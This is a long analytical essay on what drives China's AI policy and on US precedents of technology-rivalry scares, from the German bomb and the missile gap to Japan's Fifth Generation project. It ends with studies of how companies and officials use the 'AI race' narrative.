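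AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol may have made China's 2017 AI plan larger or more urgent, but neither the government nor Chinese companies needed it to take an interest in AI. Beijing had already issued an AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match. The opening lines of CSET's English translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016), give the plan's purpose as carrying out a 2015 internet policy and finding "new momentum for economic development". Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets, according to Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

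The State Council gave its own reasons in the opening chapter of the plan, translated by DigiChina as *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). It began with international competition, saying that the "major developed countries" were using AI to strengthen themselves, that China's security situation had become more complex, and that China had to take the initiative. It then said that the economy had entered a "new normal", the Party's term for slower growth, and needed a new source of growth. AI would also help with an ageing population and a damaged environment, and would let officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable.

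The same chapter frankly lists what China lacked, including major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It mentions neither AlphaGo nor the Opium War. The drafters worried about China falling behind, but did not warn that it would be beaten if it did.

The plan comes closest to mentioning foreign domination in its statement of ideology, which says AI should serve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". The phrase implies an earlier decline, which Chinese readers learned about in school. But officials under Xi use it in documents on many subjects, so it is weak evidence of why they wrote this one. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan to the public as a step towards innovation-driven development and global leadership in science, without mentioning that history.

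The plan was also open to foreigners. The State Council wanted officials to recruit leading scientists from abroad, encourage Chinese teams to work with the world's top AI institutes and promote open-source software. This doesn't disprove the influence of the humiliation, since some Qing reformers concluded from the Opium War that China should learn the foreigners' techniques in order to resist them. But it suggests that in 2017 Beijing still expected to get much of what it lacked from other countries.

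### Chips and self-reliance

Beijing wanted its own chips long before the American controls of October 2022. In April 2016 Xi called dependence on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger. The State Council's list of weaknesses followed a year later. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred American companies from selling parts to Huawei, which gave Chinese officials an example of the danger.

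The vocabulary of self-reliance is much older and comes from China's quarrel with the Soviet Union. In July 1960, as Moscow was withdrawing its experts from China, Mao told colleagues that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not share advanced technology. "Fine!" he said, because China would have found such a debt hard to repay. In the same talk, recorded in *Mao Zedong’s Talk at the Beidaihe Central Committee Work Conference (Excerpt)* (1960), he held up the Soviet Union of 1917 to 1945 as a country that had built socialism by its own efforts. By then, the United States and its allies had been restricting trade with China for a decade.

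So China has two memories to draw on. In the Opium War, foreigners forced their goods on a country that didn't want them, and in the 1950s and 1960s they refused to sell China what it needed. Chip controls resemble these refusals far more than the Opium War, and the refusals came entirely after the century of humiliation.

Official reactions to the controls fit that reading. In October 2022 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to protect its technological hegemony. She described US actions against Chinese companies as *fengsuo*, which can mean either "block" or "blockade". Her statement is probably the best official source for the idea that the controls are a new foreign blockade, but she was complaining about present conduct, and her complaint did not depend on nineteenth-century history.

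According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the controls looked like a major and perhaps existential risk to Chinese AI at the end of 2022. The early damage was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. According to the official summary, he based this call on China's current weaknesses in theory and core technology. A government with no memory of foreign conquest would probably have reached the same conclusion, since any buyer cut off by its supplier wants another one.

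In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Xu hears echoes of the Opium Wars in this remark, and it would be hard for a Chinese reader not to. The next month the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found the remark insulting and that regulators had then begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

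If that report is right, it is the best available evidence that wounded national pride changed a decision about AI. But Beijing had other motives too. Regulators had already questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, so the insult may have affected the timing more than the policy.

Commentators use the century of humiliation to explain Chinese chip policy whether Washington withholds chips or sells them. They compare withholding chips to foreign powers holding China down, and selling them to the opium trade. Because the explanation fits both policies, it can't be used to predict how Beijing will respond to either.

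### Other reasons to want AI

The desire for economic growth alone may be enough to explain China's AI policy. The State Council set targets for the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with another 10 trillion in related industries. The need for growth has since become more pressing. Xu lists the collapse in property prices, weak consumption and a working-age population that peaked in 2015. Output per person was about $14,000 in 2025, less than a sixth of the American level.

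The Party also wants control over society, and AI helped provide it. During the first years of the plan, the government installed AI surveillance widely, and Chinese companies came to dominate the world market in facial recognition. But the desire for control does not explain the whole policy well, because some AI products weaken that control. Recommendation algorithms replaced the official top stories with whatever each user liked, and chatbots can give politically awkward answers. A government that cared only about control would have limited the spread of such products.

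Commercial competition explains much of the early boom. Singer and Sheehan report that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of America's 38 per cent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent invested for their own reasons, in a home market where censorship and regulation kept out their main Western competitors. Provinces also competed by offering subsidies and research parks, partly because local officials wanted to show Beijing that they were competent. But state and market are hard to separate here. Chinese governments at various levels set up an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 plan directed this existing funding system towards AI.

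Another interpretation is that China seeks national renewal for its own sake and that foreigners are incidental. Bequelin's account of China's long history of using science to build the state supports this. *The Future of New China*, a novel that Xu describes, also celebrates renewal but ties it to foreign respect. The reformer Liang Qichao wrote it in 1902 to show his readers what science and technology could do for the country. It is set in 2062, when a prosperous Chinese republic celebrates its fiftieth anniversary and a descendant of Confucius lectures on how democracy made it a superpower. The guests include the Queen of England, the Emperor of Japan and the President of Russia. Liang imagined renewal as the moment when the powers that had beaten China came to pay their respects, so for him at least, the desire for national greatness and the desire to overcome foreign domination were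 the same.

More recent hardships may matter as much as anything before 1949. The middle-aged technology entrepreneurs Xu met in 2026 talked about famine, eating meat once a year and the Cultural Revolution. She thinks their greatest fear is that AI could return China to poverty and chaos, whether the country adopts it too slowly or too fast. Fear of foreign domination alone would not explain the worry about adopting it too fast.

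Asterisk traces ordinary people's eagerness to take up AI to the 1990s, when the state closed or restructured its old enterprises and more than 24 million workers lost their jobs. People who moved quickly into the new economy sometimes got rich, while those who hesitated were ruined. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people chase every new opportunity because it may be the last. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent called OpenClaw put on their phones. This is a fear of falling behind one's neighbours rather than behind other countries. It explains the public mood better than it explains the State Council's decisions, although the public's eagerness helps a government that wants people to use AI.

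### A constant memory and a changing policy

Chinese schools have taught the same history throughout the AI boom, while AI policy has changed direction several times. Singer and Sheehan divide the years from 2017 to mid-2025 into four periods. Leaders loosen the rules and use technology for growth when they think China is technologically weak, and tighten control when they think it is strong.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
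|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4% in 2021, after 2.3% in 2020 | Fines and investigations for technology companies, new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules, more support for companies |
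| From early 2025 | At the frontier after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak, with start-up funding down by almost half | A push to use AI everywhere, with signs of tighter control |

The second period is the hardest to explain by fear of foreign domination. Washington had just blacklisted Huawei and was urging other countries to reject it, yet Beijing acted against its own technology companies rather than protecting them. It stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after its American listing. Singer and Sheehan think officials did this because they believed China had largely caught up and could safely do so.

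In the third period, policy moved in the opposite direction. In April 2023 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, drafted rules that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the version issued in July was much softer. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles that is very close to Stalin's maxim but leaves out the history.

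Defenders of the historical explanation can reasonably reply that the maxim threatens only those who fall behind. Someone who believed it would relax when China seemed level and hurry when it seemed to be losing, which is roughly what Beijing did. A constant memory, combined with the leaders' changing view of the gap, could therefore produce the swings.

Economic growth could also explain these swings. A government is less likely to punish its companies when growth is weak, because it needs them more. Technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together before 2025, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the record up to then.

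Since DeepSeek, confidence and growth have favoured opposite policies, so the fourth period is a better test of which matters more. Beijing should tighten its control if confidence does, and hold off if growth does. So far there has been some tightening. China issued as many national requirements on AI in the first half of 2025 as in the previous three years, according to a count by the Beijing group Concordia AI that Xu cites. Singer and Sheehan add that officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly screened its investors, that some of its employees reportedly gave up their passports, and that Beijing told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

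But the restrictions on DeepSeek and on travel don't seem to reflect the confidence of 2021. They protect Chinese secrets from Americans, whereas the regulator in 2021 was worried about what Chinese citizens might read. A government can be proud of its technology and also afraid that a rival will take it, in which case its fear grows with its confidence. Singer and Sheehan, writing in July 2025, left open which way policy would go.

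Beijing tried to end its dependence on foreign chips throughout all four periods. The 2017 plan listed chips as a weakness, the economic strategy of the crackdown years stressed self-reliance, and Xi repeated the point in 2025. If the memory of foreign domination shapes any part of China's AI policy, it is most likely this one, because it hardly changed. But from 2019 onwards, American restrictions gave Beijing enough reason to persist even without that memory.

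### The same fear in other countries

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI could repeat the pattern of the nineteenth century, when a few countries industrialised first and went on to conquer or exploit most of the others. He asked his audience to imagine that somebody in San Francisco or Beijing held the complete personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in their country, and to consider whether it would still be independent or would have become a "data colony". A foreign power would not need soldiers to control such a country, he argued, because it could use what it knew about the people who run it.

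Harari's mechanism dates from a time when people thought of AI mainly as a way to watch and steer users. Governments now worry more about their suppliers. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in September 2025 that a European AI was essential for Europe's future independence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Davos in January 2026 that his country was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. Both leaders were talking about dependence rather than colonisation.

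The leaders of Canada and several European Union members want AI that no foreign government can withhold. Canada has experienced nothing like China's century of humiliation, and those EU members were among the powers that inflicted it. A country evidently doesn't need China's history to fear dependence, though that history may make the fear stronger or help a government win public support for an expensive response.

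A colonial past does not always lead people to avoid foreign AI. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment describes the choice between American and Chinese models as a practical matter for African developers, who weigh affordability, access and agency. Most of them live in countries that Europeans ruled as colonies, in many cases within living memory.

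## American precedents: Sputnik, the missile gap and Japan

American officials have acted on fear of a rival's technology several times. Between 1939 and 1983 they worried about German physics, then Soviet rockets, then Japanese computers, with fears ranging from defeat by Nazi Germany to dependence on Japanese microchips. Historians can now compare each fear with what the rival actually had, which nobody can yet do for China and AI.

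### The German bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd saw that it might lead to atomic bombs, as Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilárd, warning President Franklin Roosevelt of this possibility and noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

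The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable, because Germany had some of the best physicists in the world and in 1940 captured a Norwegian factory that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors. In 1942 Roosevelt's government put the army in charge of building an American bomb. This effort, the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion.

In the same year the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and left the physicists with a modest research programme. The Allies learned this only in November 1944, when American investigators found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Allied bomb project soon afterwards because he thought it no longer had a purpose, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which was far from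 having one.

By late 1944 the Manhattan Project had money, staff and new uses, and no longer needed a German rival to keep going. The weapons laboratories and the nuclear arsenal still exist. American companies might likewise carry on building superintelligence even if Beijing turned out not to be seeking it.

### Sputnik

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that Soviet science had overtaken their own and that Soviet missiles would soon threaten their cities.

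The Soviet achievement was real, but the missile was a poor weapon. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, says that the missile needed massive ground facilities and that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959.

The US government responded to Sputnik in 1958 by setting up NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), which pays for risky military research. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which lent money to students and supported the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted such a law for years, so Sputnik was partly a justification for it. Bird and Bird add that the government began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

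Much of this money was well spent, whether or not the Soviets were ahead in missiles. DARPA opened a computing office in 1962, and *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the office's first two decades as a golden era of interactive computing, graphics and AI. The office also produced ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The American lead in AI that worries Beijing today therefore owes something to the spending that Sputnik prompted.

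People now call almost any foreign success a "Sputnik moment" if they think it should wake Americans up. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) recall that Senator Chuck Schumer used the phrase after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) looked for the next one in fields as different as flying cars and nuclear fusion. In *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) describes today's Sputnik as an AI model trained in China by an adversary that doesn't share American values. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejects the label as Cold War thinking.

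People who call something a "Sputnik moment" usually mean that the United States has fallen behind. In 1957 it was behind in launching satellites, but the large military lag people inferred from this was mostly imaginary.

### The missile gap

After Sputnik, Americans feared that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs sooner and faster than the United States, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of them. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

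American intelligence agencies disagreed about the size of the Soviet force. Their 1960 forecasts appear in a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later figures come from the agencies' joint assessment of September 1961, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
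| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force's forecast for 1961 had been at least eight times the new joint estimate, and even the Army and Navy's had been at least double it. The true number was probably below 10, and historians usually count four launchers at the one operational site. Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

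Soviet secrecy explains part of the error. Western agencies had almost no informants in the missile programme, and President Eisenhower stopped U-2 spy plane flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The flights could not have settled the matter anyway, because analysts had to show there were no missiles in places nobody had photographed. The first fully successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Within a year the satellites had covered enough ground to rule out many suspected launch sites.

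Self-interest explains another part of the overestimate. Each armed service analysed the Soviet forces for itself, and the highest figures came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. The Air Force was slow to lower its figures, and when it dissented in September 1961, one of its reasons was that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But Khrushchev could be aggressive without the missiles, and he was bluffing about having them.

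The analysts had also misjudged Soviet intentions. Their earlier forecasts had depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, but by September 1961 they thought its leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design. Anyone who infers from China's ability to race to superintelligence that it is doing so risks the same mistake.

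The agencies were right that the Soviet Union threatened America's allies, although the danger to America was exaggerated. The September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

The Kennedy administration went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, although it knew by then that the missile gap was not real. In March 1963, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), US intelligence agencies still saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match the American force, but they expected it to offset American superiority by other means. The Soviet Union had already tried to do so in 1962 by sending medium-range missiles to Cuba. By 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. The American build-up may have encouraged the Soviet one, as the theory of the security dilemma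 predicts, though Soviet generals might have wanted the missiles anyway.

The scare also had one clear benefit, which was to speed the development of spy satellites. These later let each side check that the other was keeping to arms control treaties.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason and translate languages, and work began the following year. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take over AI, as it had taken over other American inventions. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress. Japanese companies had already beaten their American rivals in consumer electronics, and some American officials feared that the country's armed forces would come to depend on Japan for weapons components.

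Americans feared becoming dependent on Japan, an ally that nobody expected to attack. Japan may itself have been trying to become less dependent. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), saw Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as an attempt to stop copying foreign technology and gain the independence the country needed to keep advancing. China gives a similar reason for wanting its own chips.

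DARPA used competition with Japan to sell its own plans for AI. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later told Roland and Shiman that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The argument worked, and a senior congressional aide told Cooper that the $50 million he wanted for the first year was too little.

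The summary of DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), argues from military need and does not mention Japan. The plan puts the programme's cost at about $600 million over the first five years. Most of the budget for the first three years was for basic technology and research facilities. Less than a fifth was for military applications, which were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The episode is unusually good evidence of a rival serving as a justification, because the man who used the argument about Japan admitted that he didn't believe it. But the rival was also a cause, since the members of Congress who approved the money did believe the argument.

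DARPA spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and did not get the intelligent machines it had promised. It cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules, never became the general tool the plan required. But speech recognition met its goals, and a logistics program reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI. The agency also helped make massively parallel computers practical. These split a calculation among many processors, as the machines that train AI models do today.

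Japan's project strengthened its computer industry but did not take it past the United States, whose lead in AI and software grew over the decade. Roland and Shiman give DARPA only part of the credit, since private companies and other public programmes also contributed. American companies had formed a joint research venture called MCC, Europe had started the ESPRIT programme, and Britain had started the Alvey programme. *Project START* describes all three as responses to Japan.

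### Ferguson's comparison, and a dissent

Advocates of racing usually compare the United States with a country that might fall behind, but Niall Ferguson, who co-wrote the October 2026 essay on "AI empires", worries about the country that is already behind. In his June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, he compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect".

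Ferguson's argument starts with Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He expected the United States to have such models at least six months before China. Xi could therefore reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and might act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a step towards controlling its chip factories. Ferguson wants Washington to restrain itself and negotiate arms control with Beijing, including an agreement to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading.

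A six-month lead over a country with capable models of its own is much less than a monopoly. The history also supports Ferguson's diagnosis better than his remedy. He himself says that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up. He thinks China is different because it is vulnerable now, but the Soviet Union was also vulnerable in 1946, when it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and kept building its own bomb. Since June, Washington and Beijing have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which is more than Ferguson saw signs of at the time, but neither has accepted a limit on its models.

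The historian Arthur Herman had already called hopes for nuclear-style limits on AI "illusory" in an essay for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. His main evidence is that China has worked through a United Nations telecommunications body to promote facial recognition standards that suit a surveillance state. He also thinks China is a more dangerous opponent than the Soviet Union, which wanted to remake the world but never had the scientific or economic means.

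Herman's evidence shows that China uses international bodies to promote its interests, but not that it would reject or break an agreement that also protected it. American presidents signed arms control treaties with Soviet leaders they believed were seeking world domination. Herman is right that China is economically much stronger than the Soviet Union was, but this makes it harder for the United States to win by outspending China, and so gives Washington more reason to negotiate.

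### The closest precedent

The American reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is probably the closest precedent for how Washington is behaving. In both cases the rival was a major trading partner, the technology was mostly commercial, and people who wanted a policy for other reasons could use the rival to win support for it. But the precedent is a poor guide to the danger, because Japan depended on American protection, while China is a nuclear-armed opponent with a claim to Taiwan. The missile gap is a better comparison for a secretive military rival, and the fear of a German atomic bomb is a better one for a weapon that might decide a war.

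AI development differs from all the Cold War cases. The government owned the atomic bomb and ordered the missiles, but private companies build the leading AI models. Ferguson cites forecasts that they will invest up to $9 trillion in five years, while the federal centre that evaluates AI has a budget of $10 million. Washington would find this effort harder to direct or stop than the Manhattan Project. The companies also have a motive to exaggerate the threat, as the Air Force did. A political group backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that AI rules would help China gain "global AI superiority".

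The Soviet and American economies were almost separate, so neither government lost much by restricting trade. China buys American chips and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Each country can therefore hurt the other without a war, and each has companies that would suffer if trade between them stopped completely.

AI also has far more uses than a warhead. Ferguson warns that people may put a dangerous technology to military use first, noting that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors. But companies sold chatbots to the public before the Pentagon used an AI model to help choose targets in Iran. Limiting AI models might also hold back medicine and ordinary software, whereas a treaty can limit warheads without taking away anything useful. AI is also harder to count than missiles, although Americans can download and test many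 Chinese models, which they could never do with a Soviet missile.

### What analogies can establish

In these cases, American officials overestimated their rivals, even when they were well informed and sincere. That does not show that officials are overestimating China now, because the number of Soviet launchers in 1961 is not evidence about Chinese AI in 2026.

The lesson also depends on which cases are chosen. All four are famous scares, and a list of famous scares will contain many exaggerations. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Someone who began with that case would warn against complacency.

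Past cases are more useful for suggesting what to check than for judging whether a current estimate is right. The missile gap is a good reason to ask who produced an estimate of Chinese AI, whether they gain from a high figure, and whether they have confused what China could build with what it has decided to build. An official in 1960 who remembered the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb would have had good reason to ask for more satellite photographs, but would still have had to look at them to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

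## Studies of what officials, companies and media say

Several researchers have examined speeches, company filings, state media and online forums to find out who says China is catching up in AI and what they gain from saying it.

### Four readings of one chip

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day of Trump's second inauguration. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead.

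*AI is Discursive, AI is Material* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the reaction in US government texts, articles on Xinhua's website, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in the months after the release. It follows three themes in each, all of which connect a physical thing to a political story: sovereignty (the chip), scale (the data centre) and openness (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model).

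DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia made less powerful so that it could sell it in China under the export controls. The chip meant something different in each set of texts:

| Texts | Main reading of the chip | What the writers pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks | A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. |
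| Xinhua's website | A blockade that failed | DeepSeek had destroyed the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. |
| Zhihu | A continuing dependence | DeepSeek still needed CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. |
| Reddit | An investment | Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. |

The two governments' readings look like opposite sides of one contest, but public discussion didn't follow that pattern. Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but also noticed a weakness that Xinhua left out of its story of independence. Reddit users mostly discussed the chip in terms of Nvidia's share price. Neither site is a fair sample of its country, and Chinese censors remove posts they dislike, so the comparison can't show what most people thought, only that there were readings other than the official one.

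DeepSeek's own staff may not have seen their work as part of a national contest either. Viola Zhou, who reports on Chinese technology for the website Rest of World, told the Columbia Journalism Review that many of them became active on X after a release. She said they were proud of the work and discussed technical problems with researchers at American companies, while the headlines were about China competing with America.

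R1 was weak evidence for both official readings. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while selling them to China was still legal, so those purchases don't show that the controls leaked or failed. He added that DeepSeek's chief executive called access to compute the company's main obstacle, which suggests that the controls were starting to hurt. A Chinese engineer whose reply to Amodei appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* gave a less patriotic explanation than Xinhua's, saying that DeepSeek had built on published research, open code and shared engineering methods, as everyone in the field does.

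### Does talk of a race create one?

More broadly, Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps produce the evidence for it. Officials and companies say there is a race, and use this to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then cite these as proof of the race, and the cycle repeats. Liu and Widder call this "discursive-material articulation".

Chips are their clearest example. Washington restricts chip exports to China, so Nvidia designs a weaker chip for that market. A Chinese laboratory does well with it, and officials in Washington cite the result as a reason for more restrictions. Similarly, people fund data centres because they believe more compute leads to better AI, then treat the data centres as a sign that the belief is right.

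R1 should have weakened that belief, because DeepSeek seemed to have used a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals needed. US officials concluded instead that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build. They may have been right, though it looks suspicious to draw the same conclusion from opposite facts. Winter-Levy argued that a developer who can do a lot with a few chips can do much more with many, so a better method also benefits the country with the most chips.

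The cycle also has exceptions. Under the cycle, each Chinese success would lead to tighter controls, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than the one DeepSeek had used. Competition with each other gave American companies their own reasons to build data centres. Liu and Widder show that people justified the spending by talking about China, but to show that the talk caused the spending, they would need a comparable case in which nobody mentioned China.

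### What companies ask for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace the race narrative to its American promoters in *When the chips are down* (April 2026). Liu, a journalist, tells much of the same history in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. Some of the examples below come from Liu's article and others from Abiri's law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

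| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the law restricted work such as facial recognition. | Lighter regulation after a privacy scandal |
| 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A pause in American development would hand AI's power to adversaries. | No pause |
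| 2024 | A campaign that Andreessen Horowitz paid for | A California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI | The Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". | Faster building of data centres, more use of AI in government, freer use of copyrighted training data |
| 2025 | Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world. | Looser export controls |

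OpenAI's 2025 remarks come from its advice to the White House on the AI action plan. Yi-Ling Liu counts more than 30 mentions of China in that advice, at least one in every proposal. She takes this as a sign that companies now use the phrase "beating China" to get whatever they want. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told her of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

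The submissions mainly show what companies expected this White House to like, so the count is less damning than it sounds. Trump had ordered officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" before asking companies for suggestions, and Google began its reply by welcoming that goal. A company answering such a request will naturally mention China.

Altman's 2017 claim is more telling because he made it privately to intelligence officials, who could investigate it. The New Yorker reported that one of them later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's opinion, but the official was among the people Altman was trying to persuade.

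Defence companies had the most direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. He later took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The data company Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner also made money from the idea. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and mostly invests in energy, chips and data centres.

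Companies want different things from the rivalry. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, disagree over chip sales. In July 2026 most American AI laboratories joined other technology companies in an open letter about open models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the signatories warned that restrictions could deny Western companies cheap models and weaken competition at home. A study that looked only for alarm about China would miss statements like this.

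### From companies to the White House

Yi-Ling Liu also describes how the narrative spread into government. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking machines. One of its commissioners, Jason Matheny, later helped design the export controls of October 2022, along with others who had worked at the Washington think tank CSET. After ChatGPT appeared, officials adopted the idea that AGI was close and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

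Private remarks by Biden's officials are better evidence than their speeches. The news site Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with them came back to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the report as saying that they were "unusually blunt in private" that "every move, every risk" was meant to keep China from winning. They also worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but those concerns came second. A background briefing is still an attempt to influence a reporter, but officials who mainly wanted to help American companies would probably not have started by cutting off one of Nvidia's largest markets. Rivalry with China therefore looks like a cause of AI policy under Biden as well as a justification for it.

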